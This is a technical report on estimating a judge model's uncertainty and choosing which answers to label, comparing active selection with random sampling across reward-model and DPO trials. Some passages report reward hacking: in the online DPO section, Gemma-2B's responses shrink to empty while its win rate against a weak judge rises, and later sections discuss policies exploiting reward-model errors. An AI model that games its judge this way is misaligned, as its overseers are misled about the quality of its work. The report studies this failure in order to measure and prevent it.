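The two kinds of ambiguity distort the scores in opposite directions. Having several valid answers raises uncertainty, because a model that knows ten side effects of ibuprofen may give each a tenth of its probability. Vague questions lower uncertainty because the model tends to fill in the missing detail and answer confidently, as when a user asks "How many can I take a day?" without naming the drug. Goloburda and colleagues found that uncertainty was lower on vague questions than on questions the models got wrong, and that the models almost never asked for clarification. Changing the threshold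 for sending answers to pharmacists cannot by itself correct both errors.

Some models may be confident because they know only one interpretation of a question. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, give the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that has learned about only one of the films has only one answer to give, so resampling its answers will not reveal the ambiguity. Even the strongest model they tested could produce far fewer valid answers than the questions allowed.

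A method's position in a published ranking may not carry over either. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared 21 methods on trivia, school mathematics and programming. Two measures of similarity among sampled answers did best overall. But one of them, the third method in the table above, did worse than semantic entropy even on single-answer questions, and fell further behind when Goloburda and colleagues mixed in the other kinds of question.

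Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) report in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* that about 16% of questions are ambiguous even in TriviaQA. They trained a model to predict whether a question is ambiguous and used its output to adjust the uncertainty scores. For Qwen3-14B, this raised semantic entropy's prediction–rejection ratio on TriviaQA from 0.641 to 0.759. The gain is evidence that error prediction can be improved, but ambiguity may not explain most of it. The true ambiguity labels raised the ratio only to 0.673, and the predictor was not very accurate, with an AUROC of about 0.62. Its output probably also carried other information about likely errors.

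The developer should therefore include vague questions and questions with several good answers in the test set, and report results for each type separately. An estimate can still work on these questions if it uses information besides the model's own predictions, such as the label counts in Lail's method.

### How often leading models guess

A factual test of a more practical kind is AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which measures whether models decline to answer when they lack a fact. The current version has 3,000 open-answer questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, and covers subjects such as law, health and software engineering. Its main measure of guessing is

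hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page lists fall 2026 hallucination rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answers more questions correctly than any model except Claude Fable 5.2, but a model with high accuracy can still guess often. In an April test on an earlier version of the benchmark, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but its hallucination rate was 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

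The benchmark also gives a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% correctly and had a net score of 46, so it was wrong on about 22% of all questions. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and its 11% hallucination rate imply that it was right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%. Gemini had the higher net score despite fewer correct answers because it declined to answer much more often instead of giving a wrong answer.

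A low rate alone is weak evidence that a model can identify questions it would answer wrongly, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters. Gemini 4 Carbon's result is more convincing because about 93% of its clearly right or wrong answers were right, while no model in the fall results got more than 68% of all the questions right. Gemini 4 Carbon therefore cannot have been declining questions at random.

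The benchmark is still a limited test of how well a model estimates epistemic uncertainty. It records only whether the model answers or declines each question, so a developer cannot use it to rank the answers by uncertainty. Training could also lower the rate by making a model more reluctant to answer anything difficult. To tell whether the model declined out of reluctance or lack of knowledge, a developer would have to make it answer the questions it declined and count how many it got wrong. Because the benchmark consists of factual questions, a good result would not show whether the model knows which behavior its overseers will accept.

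### Pass or fail, by use

The developer needs only the tests relevant to how it will use the estimate. If it always sends pharmacists the 500 most uncertain answers, only the ranking matters. If it sends every answer with confidence below 80%, the probabilities near 80% must also be calibrated. Total uncertainty may be enough for deferral, but choosing labels to train on requires the epistemic part.

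Penalizing reward means subtracting an amount based on the estimated uncertainty from the judge's score during training, so that the policy gains less from answers the judge may be overrating. The uncertainty estimate needs to be tested on answers from a policy that has already trained against the judge, because training favors answers the judge overrates.

| Use | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting labels | Epistemic uncertainty correlates with actual error on old and held-out topics, and stays low where well-informed pharmacists disagree | It orders answers much as total uncertainty does, or mostly selects questions with several good answers |
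| Deferral | Pharmacists reject many more of the 500 most doubtful answers than of 500 random ones, on new topics as well as old | AUROC is near 0.5 on an important topic, or the judge is confident about answers to vague questions |
| Penalizing reward | Uncertainty is highest where the judge's score most exceeds the pharmacists' verdict, and the penalty is about as large as the excess | Answers that score highly but that pharmacists reject have low uncertainty |

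## Choosing which inputs to label

Even if its epistemic estimate passes the test for selecting labels, the medicines developer still needs a rule that turns the estimate into a list of answers for the pharmacists. The rule works inside a loop, which Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, describe for image classifiers. For the developer, the loop would look like this:

1. Gather a pool of unlabeled answers, and train a first judge on a small random sample that the pharmacists have labeled.
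2. Score every remaining answer with the selection rule.
3. Send the pharmacists a batch, usually the answers with the highest scores.
4. Add their verdicts to the training set and retrain the judge.
5. Go back to step 2, unless the budget has run out or the judge's accuracy on a separate random sample has stopped improving.

Retraining after every verdict would make each choice of input better informed, but the pharmacists would have to wait while the judge trained. Most developers therefore select inputs in batches.

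### The main selection rules

As before, φ(x) is what the network passes to its final layer for input *x*.

| Rule | Score for input *x* | Uncertainty it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Least confidence | 1 − P(most likely label) | Total |
| Information gain | H(average prediction) − average of H(individual predictions) | Epistemic |
| Thompson sampling | The reward predicted by one randomly chosen ensemble member | Epistemic |
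| Expected model change | Σ P(label) × size of the gradient that label would cause | Total |
| Coverage | Distance from φ(x) to the nearest labeled example | None |

Least confidence needs only one model. With two possible labels, it ranks inputs in the same order as entropy. *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (Lowell, Lipton and Wallace, 2018) describes entropy as perhaps the most widely used score.

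Researchers often call information gain, the epistemic part of the entropy formula, BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement). An older rule, query by committee, can score an input by how far each member's prediction diverges from the committee's average. If the score is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, it equals information gain. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, use a simpler score, the variance of the members' probabilities.

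Thompson sampling selects an answer if one plausible version of the reward model rates it highly. It therefore gathers labels on answers that might be good and few on answers that every version rates poorly. This suits a developer looking for better responses more than one who wants a reward model that is accurate across all answers.

Expected model change sounds as if it should measure what the judge has left to learn, but it can behave much like least confidence. Suppose the judge gives an answer probability *p* of acceptance and we consider only its final layer, trained with log loss. An acceptance would cause a gradient of size (1 − *p*)‖φ(x)‖, and a rejection one of size *p*‖φ(x)‖. Weighting these by their probabilities gives

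expected change = 2*p*(1 − *p*)‖φ(x)‖

This is largest at *p* = 0.5, whether the judge is ignorant or the pharmacists are divided.

Coverage rules spread the labels over the pool without using the model's predictions. Core-set selection, for example, is designed to leave no input far from a labeled one. BADGE combines coverage with uncertainty by choosing inputs that would produce large gradients in different directions.

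### How bisection saves labels

*Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (Dasgupta, 2005) uses a threshold on a line to show why choosing which inputs to label is attractive. Suppose the developer's answers differ only in the recommended dose, on a scale from 0 to 1, and pharmacists accept every dose below some maximum and reject all those above it. The judge has to locate the maximum to within 0.001.

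With random labels, finding the maximum dose to within 1/1,000 of the range takes on the order of 1,000 labels, because the developer has to wait until some happen to fall that close to it. With bisection, the pharmacists first judge a dose of 0.5. If they accept it, the maximum must be higher, so they judge 0.75 next. Each verdict halves the remaining range, so ten verdicts reduce it to 1/1,024 of its original size. In general, random sampling needs about 1/ε labels to reach an error of ε, while bisection needs about log₂(1/ε). The developer still needs a pool of about 1/ε unlabeled answers to choose from.

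The same idea works for more complicated rules. The developer lists every rule the pharmacists might be following, asks about the answer on which the remaining rules are most evenly split, and deletes the rules that turn out wrong. Price and Zhou (2023), in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*, cite a guarantee that if any method can identify the right rule with *m* labels, this one needs at most about *m* times the logarithm of the number of rules. Each candidate rule gives a definite verdict on every answer, so there is no aleatoric uncertainty, and least confidence and information gain choose the same answer.

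### Rare exceptions and noisy labels

Rare harmful answers are much more like a narrow band of rejected doses than like a maximum dose. Suppose the pharmacists accept every dose except those in one band covering 0.1% of the answers. From each acceptance, the developer learns only that the band is somewhere else, so finding it takes on the order of 1,000 labels whichever rule the developer uses. The developer can bisect only after a pharmacist has rejected a dose. Dasgupta proves that the same difficulty arises for straight-line boundaries in two dimensions. If the band covered 10% of the answers, about ten random labels would find it on average, and another 20 would locate both its edges to within 0.001.

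Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman prove that active learning helps in the limit even for problems like these, and they warn against reading too much into such results. In the band example, the number of labels needed for the initial search depends on the width of the band, not on the accuracy the developer wants. At high enough accuracy, bisection therefore saves more labels than the search uses, but a developer with 500 labels a day may never finish the search.

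Label noise sets a limit on every class of problem. As *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) explains, it takes about 1/ε² labels to tell a probability of 1/2 + ε from one of 1/2 − ε. To learn whether 51% or 49% of pharmacists would accept a type of answer, the developer would need on the order of 10,000 verdicts, or 20 days of its budget. Price and Zhou give the general lower bound as

labels needed ≥ constant × *d* × η² / ε²

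where η is the error rate of the best available classifier, ε is the additional error the developer will tolerate, and *d* measures how flexible the class of classifiers is. If η is well above ε, halving ε quadruples the number of labels, and the exponential saving is gone.

*Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) proves that active learning still reduces the number of labels needed for every class of classifiers when labels are noisy, which was an open question for about two decades. The main term in the number of labels shrinks by a factor proportional to η, the error rate of the best classifier in the class. Ignoring constants, active learning would need about a tenth as many labels as random sampling if that classifier is wrong 10% of the time, and two-fifths as many if it is wrong 40% of the time. The guarantee is for an algorithm designed for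 the proof, so it does not cover least confidence or information gain.

*Interactive Machine Learning* also describes a way to avoid the noise limit. If a classifier may abstain on the hardest cases, and the measure of error allows for abstentions, exponential savings in labels are again possible in general. This applies to a judge that can defer to the pharmacists, because it does not have to learn which side of 50% a divisive answer falls on.

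### Pretrained models and human judgments

The favorable theory assumes that one of the candidate rules is right, that the algorithm can compare them all, and that each label reliably eliminates some. None of these conditions holds when a fine-tuned language model judges open-ended answers. For example, the developer can compare only a few ensemble members, not every function the network might learn.

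Ensemble members fine-tuned from one pretrained model also tend to disagree too little. Gleave and Irving conjecture that fine-tuning keeps each member close to the pretrained model, which reduces both the number of labels needed and the disagreement between members. Because fine-tuning already needs fewer labels, a selection rule has fewer left to save.

The noise in human preferences varies greatly from one comparison to the next. If every comparison were equally noisy, ranking by total uncertainty would give much the same order as ranking by epistemic uncertainty. Gleave and Irving believe that the noise in the summaries they studied was often large enough to hide the epistemic uncertainty.

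### Problems the model solves about half the time

Developers widely use a rule much like least confidence in one setting, the training of language models by reinforcement on mathematics problems and other tasks that a program can check. Checking answers this way takes very little effort, so the rule saves computation rather than expert time. The developer measures the model's *pass rate*, the share *p* of its attempts at a problem that succeed, and favors problems where *p* is near 0.5.

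The reason lies in how the training works. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model makes perhaps eight attempts at each problem, and every attempt earns 1 or 0. Training then reinforces each attempt in proportion to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The variance of the reward is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that an attempt succeeds. This is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 and 0.0475 at *p* = 0.05. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) calls this variance the problem's learnability and estimates it from repeated attempts.

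The peak at 0.5 is quite broad in practice. *ThinkPrior* (2026) points out that, after the division by the standard deviation, a group with one success has as large a total squared advantage as an evenly split group. What matters then is the chance of getting a mixed group, which for eight attempts is

1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸

This is 0.992 at *p* = 0.5, 0.83 at *p* = 0.2 and 0.337 at *p* = 0.05.

The rule needs no estimate of epistemic uncertainty because it measures the model's inconsistency directly, through repeated attempts at a problem. Unlike a 50% acceptance rate among pharmacists, a 50% pass rate on a checkable problem reflects variation that comes from the model and that training can remove, because the problem has a right answer.

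Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested the rule on Qwen2.5-3B in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*. The model attempted each problem 16 times during training, and the researchers discarded problems whose pass rates fell outside a chosen range. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Pass rates kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| All | 26.3 |
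| Above 0 and below 1 | 27.3 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 29.8 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 30.1 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 29.9 |

A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 39.6 to 41.8 with the 0.3 to 0.7 range. Removing only the easy problems or only the hard ones gave the smaller model between 23.8 and 25.9, worse than no filter. With the narrowest range, training passed the unfiltered run's best validation score in less than half as many steps, but it needed many more attempts to fill each batch. The differences between neighboring rows are too small to show which range is best. One of the benchmarks appears to have only 30 problems, so one extra success on it raises the average by 0.7 points.

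Bae and colleagues also offer a proof, but it is weaker than their experiment. They state that the divergence between the current policy and the optimal one is at least *p*(1 − *p*)/(2β²), where β sets the penalty for changing the policy. Their own formula for this divergence, log(1 − *p* + *p*e^(1/β)) − *p*/β, gives 0.035 at *p* = 0.9 and β = 1, which is below the claimed minimum of 0.045. The variance expression approximates the divergence well when β is large, but it is not a general lower bound.

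Results from 2026 are clearer evidence for faster training than for higher final accuracy. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) used a small model to predict difficulty, which avoids wasting attempts on problems that the filter will discard. The method favored intermediate difficulty and variety, and it trained up to twice as fast as uniform sampling, with better performance.

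*Prompt Replay* (Baroian and Berger, 2026) filled up to three-quarters of each batch with reused problems whose pass rates were near 0.5. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B improved faster at first, but ordinary training eventually caught up. Baroian and Berger attribute this to overly aggressive reuse. They also warn that a model trained only on problems in the middle range can forget how to solve easy ones and may never start solving hard ones.

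Pass rates also go out of date as the model improves. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) found that many problems chosen from past results had become too easy, and added a second check against the current model. A 50% pass rate may not be the best target. *Actor-Curator* (2026) trained a separate model to choose problems and reached higher peak scores than a method that aimed for 50%. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) ordered logic problems from easy to hard and found no consistent gain over uniform sampling.

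### How selection goes wrong

When people supply the labels, the loop can fail with no obvious sign, because the judge keeps training and the pharmacists keep labeling. The developer has to check for each failure separately.

| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The rule chooses noise | Second opinions overturn more verdicts on chosen answers than on random ones |
| Batches contain near-duplicates | Answers within a batch are more alike than random ones, and results worsen as batches grow |
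| The test set is biased | The judge's accuracy on chosen answers differs from its accuracy on random ones |
| The labels suit only one model | A new judge learns no more from the chosen labels than from equally many random ones |

Near-duplicates get into a batch because the rule scores each answer separately. Suppose the pool contains ten rewordings of answer B, on which two versions of the judge gave 0.99 and 0.01. Each rewording has an information gain of 0.92 bits, so the batch's total score is 9.2 bits. But all ten verdicts together can provide at most 1 bit about which of the two versions is right. After the first verdict, the other nine would add almost no information.

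Kirsch and colleagues reproduced this by making three slightly different copies of every image in a set of handwritten digits. Choosing the ten highest-scoring images each time did worse than choosing at random. Their remedy, BatchBALD, scores the information gain of the whole batch:

batch score = H(all labels together) − average of H(all labels together, given one version)

BatchBALD builds the batch one input at a time, adding the one that raises this score most, which guarantees at least 63% of the best possible score. On the original digits, it reached 95% accuracy with a median of 200 labels, compared with 250 when inputs were scored separately. However, *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) shows that BatchBALD can still pick similar inputs where aleatoric uncertainty is high.

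A biased test set misleads the developer about the judge's accuracy. Suppose a pool of 10,000 answers contains 1,000 doubtful ones, of which the judge gets 60% right, and 9,000 routine ones, of which it gets 95% right. Its accuracy on the whole pool is 91.5%. If the pharmacists label 400 doubtful answers and 100 routine ones, its accuracy on those 500 will be about 67%.

The developer can correct this by weighting each verdict by the inverse of its chance of selection. A doubtful answer then counts as 2.5 answers and a routine one as 90, which brings the estimate back to 91.5%. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) notes that such weights add variance, and here one mistake on a routine answer would move the estimate by 0.9 points. The correction also fails if the developer always takes the 500 highest scores, because the remaining answers then have no chance of selection.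 Reserving some of each day's labels for randomly chosen answers is simpler. Lowell and colleagues point out that developers need such labels anyway to check that a selection rule works, which reduces the labeling that the rule saves.

For training, the bias can be harmless or even useful. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) found that leaving it uncorrected can help large neural networks generalize when they have few labels.

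Labels usually outlast the model used to select inputs for labeling, since developers replace models often and labels are expensive. Lowell and colleagues trained one type of text classifier on labeled examples that another type had selected. In a test on movie reviews, a recurrent network reached 67.2% accuracy when trained on randomly selected reviews, but only 65.1% and 65.8% when trained on reviews selected by two other types of model.

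Labels chosen with one model are more useful for training another when the two are closely related. Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023), in *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*, moved labels between the pretrained language models BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. The transferred labels beat randomly chosen ones in 40 of 72 combinations of models, datasets and selection rules, and did worse in 17. Only 5 combinations did worse when the researchers disregarded performance during the first 500 labels. Selecting by entropy accounted for 11 of the 17 failures, and BADGE, which uses both uncertainty and diversity, accounted for 2. A developer that expects to replace its judge after collecting only a few hundred labels therefore has good reason to combine uncertainty with diversity.

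## Comparing uncertainty-based selection with random sampling

A selection rule takes computing and engineering time, so it has to save enough labels compared with random sampling to justify using it. The evidence that it does so for pretrained language models is mixed. Some published comparisons, including the one with the largest reported saving, change more than which inputs are labeled.

### Early trials on classifiers and search engines

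The first trials on BERT-type classifiers often found gains, but these depended heavily on how researchers fine-tuned the model. *On the Importance of Effectively Adapting Pretrained Language Models for Active Learning* (Margatina, Barrault and Aletras, 2021) compared several selection rules with random sampling on five text classification datasets. With standard fine-tuning, all the rules needed similar numbers of labels, although selecting by entropy was generally best.

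Better training improved accuracy far more than uncertainty-based selection did. Margatina and colleagues continued BERT's pretraining on the unlabeled pool, then fine-tuned it for up to 20 passes over the labeled data instead of a fixed three. With about 2% of the data labeled, and entropy selection used in both setups, these changes raised accuracy by 45, 30 and 12 percentage points on three of the datasets. When a developer has only a few hundred labels, poor training can therefore reduce accuracy by more than a selection rule is likely to improve it.

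Small classifiers can still benefit a great deal from uncertainty-based selection. *LLM on a Budget* (Luccioli, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025), a Federal Reserve study, used a large language model to label training texts for DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, and four classical models, including random forests. The selection rule favored uncertain texts but accepted or rejected each one partly at random. In the best case across several datasets, it needed 80% fewer labels than random sampling. The study avoided the problem of disagreement among human annotators, because the labels came from a language model.

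Results were worse for search rankers, models that order documents by their relevance to a query. *Annotating Data for Fine-Tuning a Neural Ranker?* (Althammer, Zuccon and colleagues, 2023) tested three types of ranker with selection by uncertainty, by committee disagreement and by diversity. None of these rules was significantly better than random sampling. Yet at some training sizes, the best random subset produced a significantly better ranker than the worst, so good subsets existed but the rules did not select them. The rules also required people to assess more passages to build a training set of a given size, so they did worse than random sampling for the same labeling cost.

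### A null result on reward models

Reward models are closer to the judge the medicines developer needs. Gleave and Irving trained one with 417 million parameters on people's choices between two summaries of a Reddit post. Their algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random from a pool of about 93,000, revealed the label of the one the selection rule ranked highest, and repeated this until it had 4,096 labels.

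One study compared random sampling with three uncertainty-based selection rules: least confidence, Thompson sampling and the variance of an ensemble's predictions. Each ensemble member started as a copy of the same pretrained model with a new random final layer, and was trained on a random half of the labels. Over five training runs, none of the rules did significantly better than random sampling, either on Reddit posts or on news articles, which were absent from the training data.

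To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a separate model on all the labels and treated its probabilities as the truth. They generated new labels from those probabilities, trained ensembles on them, and compared each ensemble's disagreement with its actual error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with 3 members and reached a maximum of 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained no more than 13% of the variation in error. The ensemble's average predictions were still well calibrated. Gleave and Irving largely blame the poor estimates for the null result, because selection by variance had worked in earlier research on simulated robots and Atari games.

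I would expect even a correlation of 0.36 to help a little.

If disagreement and error were both normally distributed, the comparison with the most disagreement out of 16 would have an error about 0.6 standard deviations above average. But a modest saving in labels could easily have gone undetected in the trial, because a 417-million-parameter model trained on the full dataset agreed with people's choices only 62% of the time, give or take 3 points, while guessing would give 50%. Gleave and Irving also warn that they tested a single narrow task, and that a fixed pool may understate the benefit of active learning because newly written summaries could be more informative.

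Shah and colleagues cite this trial to support their claim that active learning often fails to find inputs that break the policy, but Gleave and Irving did not test that. They used comparisons between ordinary summaries and measured average accuracy. A selection rule that is no better than random sampling on average could still be good at finding rare failures.

### The same data with more varied prompts

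Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, returned to the Reddit comparisons and got a better result. They also used a fixed pool and real human labels, but their rule adds a second term to information gain:

score = information gain + β × entropy of the chosen prompts

The entropy term favors prompts whose embeddings are far from those of the prompts already chosen, and β sets its weight. The algorithm updates this term after every choice within a batch, which takes little computation and keeps out near-duplicates. Compared with random sampling, the rule needed about 33% fewer labels on the Reddit data and 68% fewer on news articles.

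Melo and colleagues attribute Gleave and Irving's null result to poor uncertainty estimates and redundant batches. Redundancy is the less convincing explanation because Gleave and Irving drew 16 new random candidates for every label, which makes it hard for near-duplicates to fill a batch. The two trials also used different measures. Melo and colleagues report log-likelihood, which improves when a model's probabilities get better even if it still predicts the same winners. The 33% saving also does not show how much epistemic uncertainty contributed on its own, because the entropy term needs neither labels nor an ensemble.

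### Selecting pairs for direct preference optimization

Many developers train the policy on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. In the online version, the policy generates new responses throughout training, and a judge labels pairs of them.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested active selection in online DPO on four models with up to 7 billion parameters. They used several reward models and GPT-5 models as judges, and ran each combination three times. Their main measure was the win rate, which is how often the judge prefers the trained policy's response to the starting model's.

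Active selection did not consistently improve on random selection. With GPT-5 as the judge and Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, the win rate was 54.7% after random selection and 49.0% after active selection. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of dataset, judge and model, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. Each cycle of selection and training took 9 seconds with random selection and 181 seconds with active selection. A developer who pays pharmacists for labels might accept the extra time, but only if active selection improved the result.

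Active selection seemed to prevent some training failures. A policy can learn to score well with a weak judge while becoming useless. In one example, Gemma-2B's responses got shorter until all 16 sampled responses were empty, while its win rate rose above 70%. Oh and colleagues therefore measured accuracy on seven general benchmarks as well. When they trained Gemma-2B to be harmless, random selection lowered its average accuracy by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another. With active selection, the change was less than half a point.

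This benefit is uncertain because each average covers only three runs. The spread behind the 9.6-point drop is consistent with one collapsed run and two normal ones. Active selection also did not prevent every collapse. Across the 27 combinations, average accuracy fell by more than 9 points in six cases with random selection and three with active selection.

The trial also provides little evidence about epistemic uncertainty, because its selection rule did not measure it. The rule first picked the prompts on which the policy's responses had the highest entropy, a measure of total uncertainty. It then picked the pairs with the largest gap in implied reward, a score that DPO derives from how much training has raised each response's probability. A large gap means the policy already strongly favors one response.

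Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, found that an older rule that also uses the reward gap did well on Gemma-2B but did worse than random sampling on Llama-2-7B. They suggest that the policy is often wrong about pairs with large gaps early in training, so labeling them is useful, but that it is usually right about them later, when labels add little.

Their own rule comes closer to measuring epistemic uncertainty:

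score = √(gᵀ V⁻¹ g)

Here *g* is the difference between the gradients of the two responses' implied rewards, and V is the sum of *g g*ᵀ over the pairs chosen so far. As with the last-layer Laplace approximation, the score is high when *g* points in a direction that is rare among the earlier pairs, so the rule also favors variety.

Lin and colleagues chose 50 of 3,000 pairs in each round and trained three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Policies trained on the selected pairs received higher average rewards than those trained on random pairs. However, for each task, the same reward model labeled the pairs and scored the final policies, so the higher rewards could reflect either better responses or responses that exploit the reward model's errors. Lin and colleagues also note that the choice of selection rule tends to matter less for larger models.

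### Google DeepMind's tenfold saving

Asghari and colleagues reported the largest reduction in labels, using the epistemic neural network described earlier to choose which responses to label. Their nine-billion-parameter policy needed fewer than 20,000 preference labels to match the win rate that ordinary offline training reached with 200,000.

In offline training, the developer collects all labels on the starting policy's responses, then trains a reward model, and then the policy. Asghari and colleagues instead updated both models after every 64 labels, so later labels covered responses from an improved policy. For each prompt, the policy generated 16 responses, and the algorithm requested a label for the pair on which the ensemble's predictions varied most.

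The algorithm selected responses but took the prompts in random order, so this trial did not test the medicines developer's main decision, which is which of 100,000 questions deserve a pharmacist's time. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices simulated the human feedback, and the same model judged the final policies.

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels would match a billion collected offline. They fitted a curve to each method's win rates and extended it. For offline training, the projection extends to 5,000 times the 200,000 labels used in the experiment.

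Even the measured tenfold saving combines the effects of online updating and uncertainty. A fairer baseline in the same trial also used online updating but chose two of the 16 responses at random to label. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online updating and uncertainty each bring large gains, but they show the difference between random and uncertainty-based selection only as curves and do not state how many labels uncertainty saved.

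Some of that difference may come from comparing more varied responses. Two random responses to a simple question often mean the same thing, so a label on them provides almost no information. A rule that picked the two least similar responses would also avoid such pairs without needing an ensemble, but the trial did not include one.

Its 2024 predecessor isolates the effect of uncertainty better. Dwaracherla and colleagues kept the policy, Gemini Nano, unchanged and trained only a reward model, which picked the best of 100 responses to each test prompt. They compared four ways to choose two of 100 responses for labeling:

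| Rule | How it chooses | Uses uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Two random responses | No |
| Boltzmann | At random, but favoring responses with high predicted reward | No |
| Infomax | The pair on which ensemble members disagree most | Yes |
| Double Thompson sampling | The favorites of two randomly chosen ensemble members | Yes |

Double Thompson sampling performed as well with about 3,000 labels as passive selection did with 30,000. It also did much better than Boltzmann, the best of the rules that relied on a single reward estimate. This is good evidence that using uncertainty estimates helped, although a simulator again provided both the labels and the final scores.

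Infomax did well at first but later fell far behind, perhaps because it used labels on responses that were clearly poor. Asghari and colleagues nevertheless used a rule of this kind in 2026. It may have worked better there because their policy improved during training and produced fewer poor responses.

### The same kind of estimate with the opposite result

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, also used an epistemic neural network but found that some of these rules did worse than random sampling. They collected responses to each prompt from 30 open models and had a language model judge the chosen pair. They then used the labels to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model.

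The table shows the improvement over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The DPO column averages four benchmarks, and the last column is a benchmark for reward models. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 in the DPO column and 0.02 in the last column as significant.

| Rule | Pair it selects | DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 0.046 | 0.278 |
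| InfoMax | The most uncertain comparison | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two that might be best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | One that might be best and one that might be worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| MaxMin | The best and worst after judging all 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | One from a large model and one from a small model | 0.137 | 0.100 |

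A large gap in quality between the two responses mattered most for DPO. The two rules that use uncertainty to find such a gap did better with 5,000 to 10,000 labels than random sampling did with 60,000. But DeltaQwen, which uses no uncertainty estimates or labels, did best. It assumes that the response from a model with 32 billion parameters is better than one from a model with 0.6 billion. For training reward models, DeltaQwen did far worse than random sampling, probably because its pairs lacked variety.

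InfoMax came close to a significant gain for reward models, and DeltaUCB clearly achieved one. It is unclear how much of DeltaUCB's gain came from uncertainty, because Melikidze and colleagues did not test a rule that pairs the highest and lowest predictions of a single reward model, which would target the same gap without an ensemble.

### What could reconcile the results

| Trial | Responses | Labels | Result compared with random selection |
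|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | Fixed pool | People | No gain |
| Melo and colleagues | Fixed pool | People | 33% to 68% fewer labels |
| Oh and colleagues | Fresh | AI judges | No consistent gain |
| Lin and colleagues | Fresh | Reward model | Higher reward |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Fresh | Simulator | About 90% fewer labels |
| Asghari and colleagues | Fresh | Simulator | A gain of unstated size |
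| Melikidze and colleagues | From 30 fixed models | AI judge | Depends on the rule and the use |

Fresh responses alone cannot explain the pattern, since Melo and colleagues found a gain without them and Oh and colleagues found none with them. They do give a good selection rule more pairs to choose from, since 16 responses make 120 pairs and 100 make 4,950. But fresh responses also strengthen the random baseline, because they show what the current policy gets wrong. Oh and colleagues suggest this is why random selection did so well in their trial.

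The quality of the uncertainty estimate probably matters more. Gleave and Irving's ensemble tracked error poorly, and Oh and colleagues did not estimate epistemic uncertainty at all. Gleave and Irving suspected shared pretraining, but that cannot fully explain their result, because the successful ensembles also shared a pretrained model. Those ensembles may have worked because their designs kept the heads different from one another, or because of the selection rules used with them. We cannot tell which without the correlation between disagreement and error in each trial.

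Noisy labels are a weaker explanation, because active selection still worked in Dwaracherla and colleagues' simulator, where two labels for the same pair agreed only about 62% of the time. That is within the 60% to 75% range that Melo and colleagues cite for agreement among people. However, the simulator's noise followed the Bradley-Terry formula that the reward model assumed, and people's choices may not.

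The two 2026 trials with epistemic neural networks conflict largely because they used the labels differently. In DPO, the labeled pair is the training example, so the policy learns little from two similarly good responses. Asghari and colleagues instead used the labels to train a reward model, then trained the policy partly on the responses that this model scored highest and lowest, whether or not those pairs had labels. Their method could therefore request labels on uncertain pairs and still train the policy on pairs with a large gap in score.

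### An experiment that would decide

A decisive trial would give every selection rule the same starting policy, prompts, number of fresh responses, update schedule and label budget. It would compare at least five rules: random pairs, the least similar responses, the largest gap predicted by a single reward model, the highest total uncertainty and the highest epistemic uncertainty. A second part would also let each rule choose the prompts.

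The researchers would also vary the quality of the uncertainty estimate, for example by using ensembles of 3, 10 and 100 heads, and measure how well each estimate tracks error on a random test set. People would supply the labels, and different people would compare the final policies without knowing which selection rule had produced each response. About 800 comparisons would usually distinguish a 55% win rate from 50% for one pair of policies, but the researchers would need several training runs per rule because results can vary a lot between runs.

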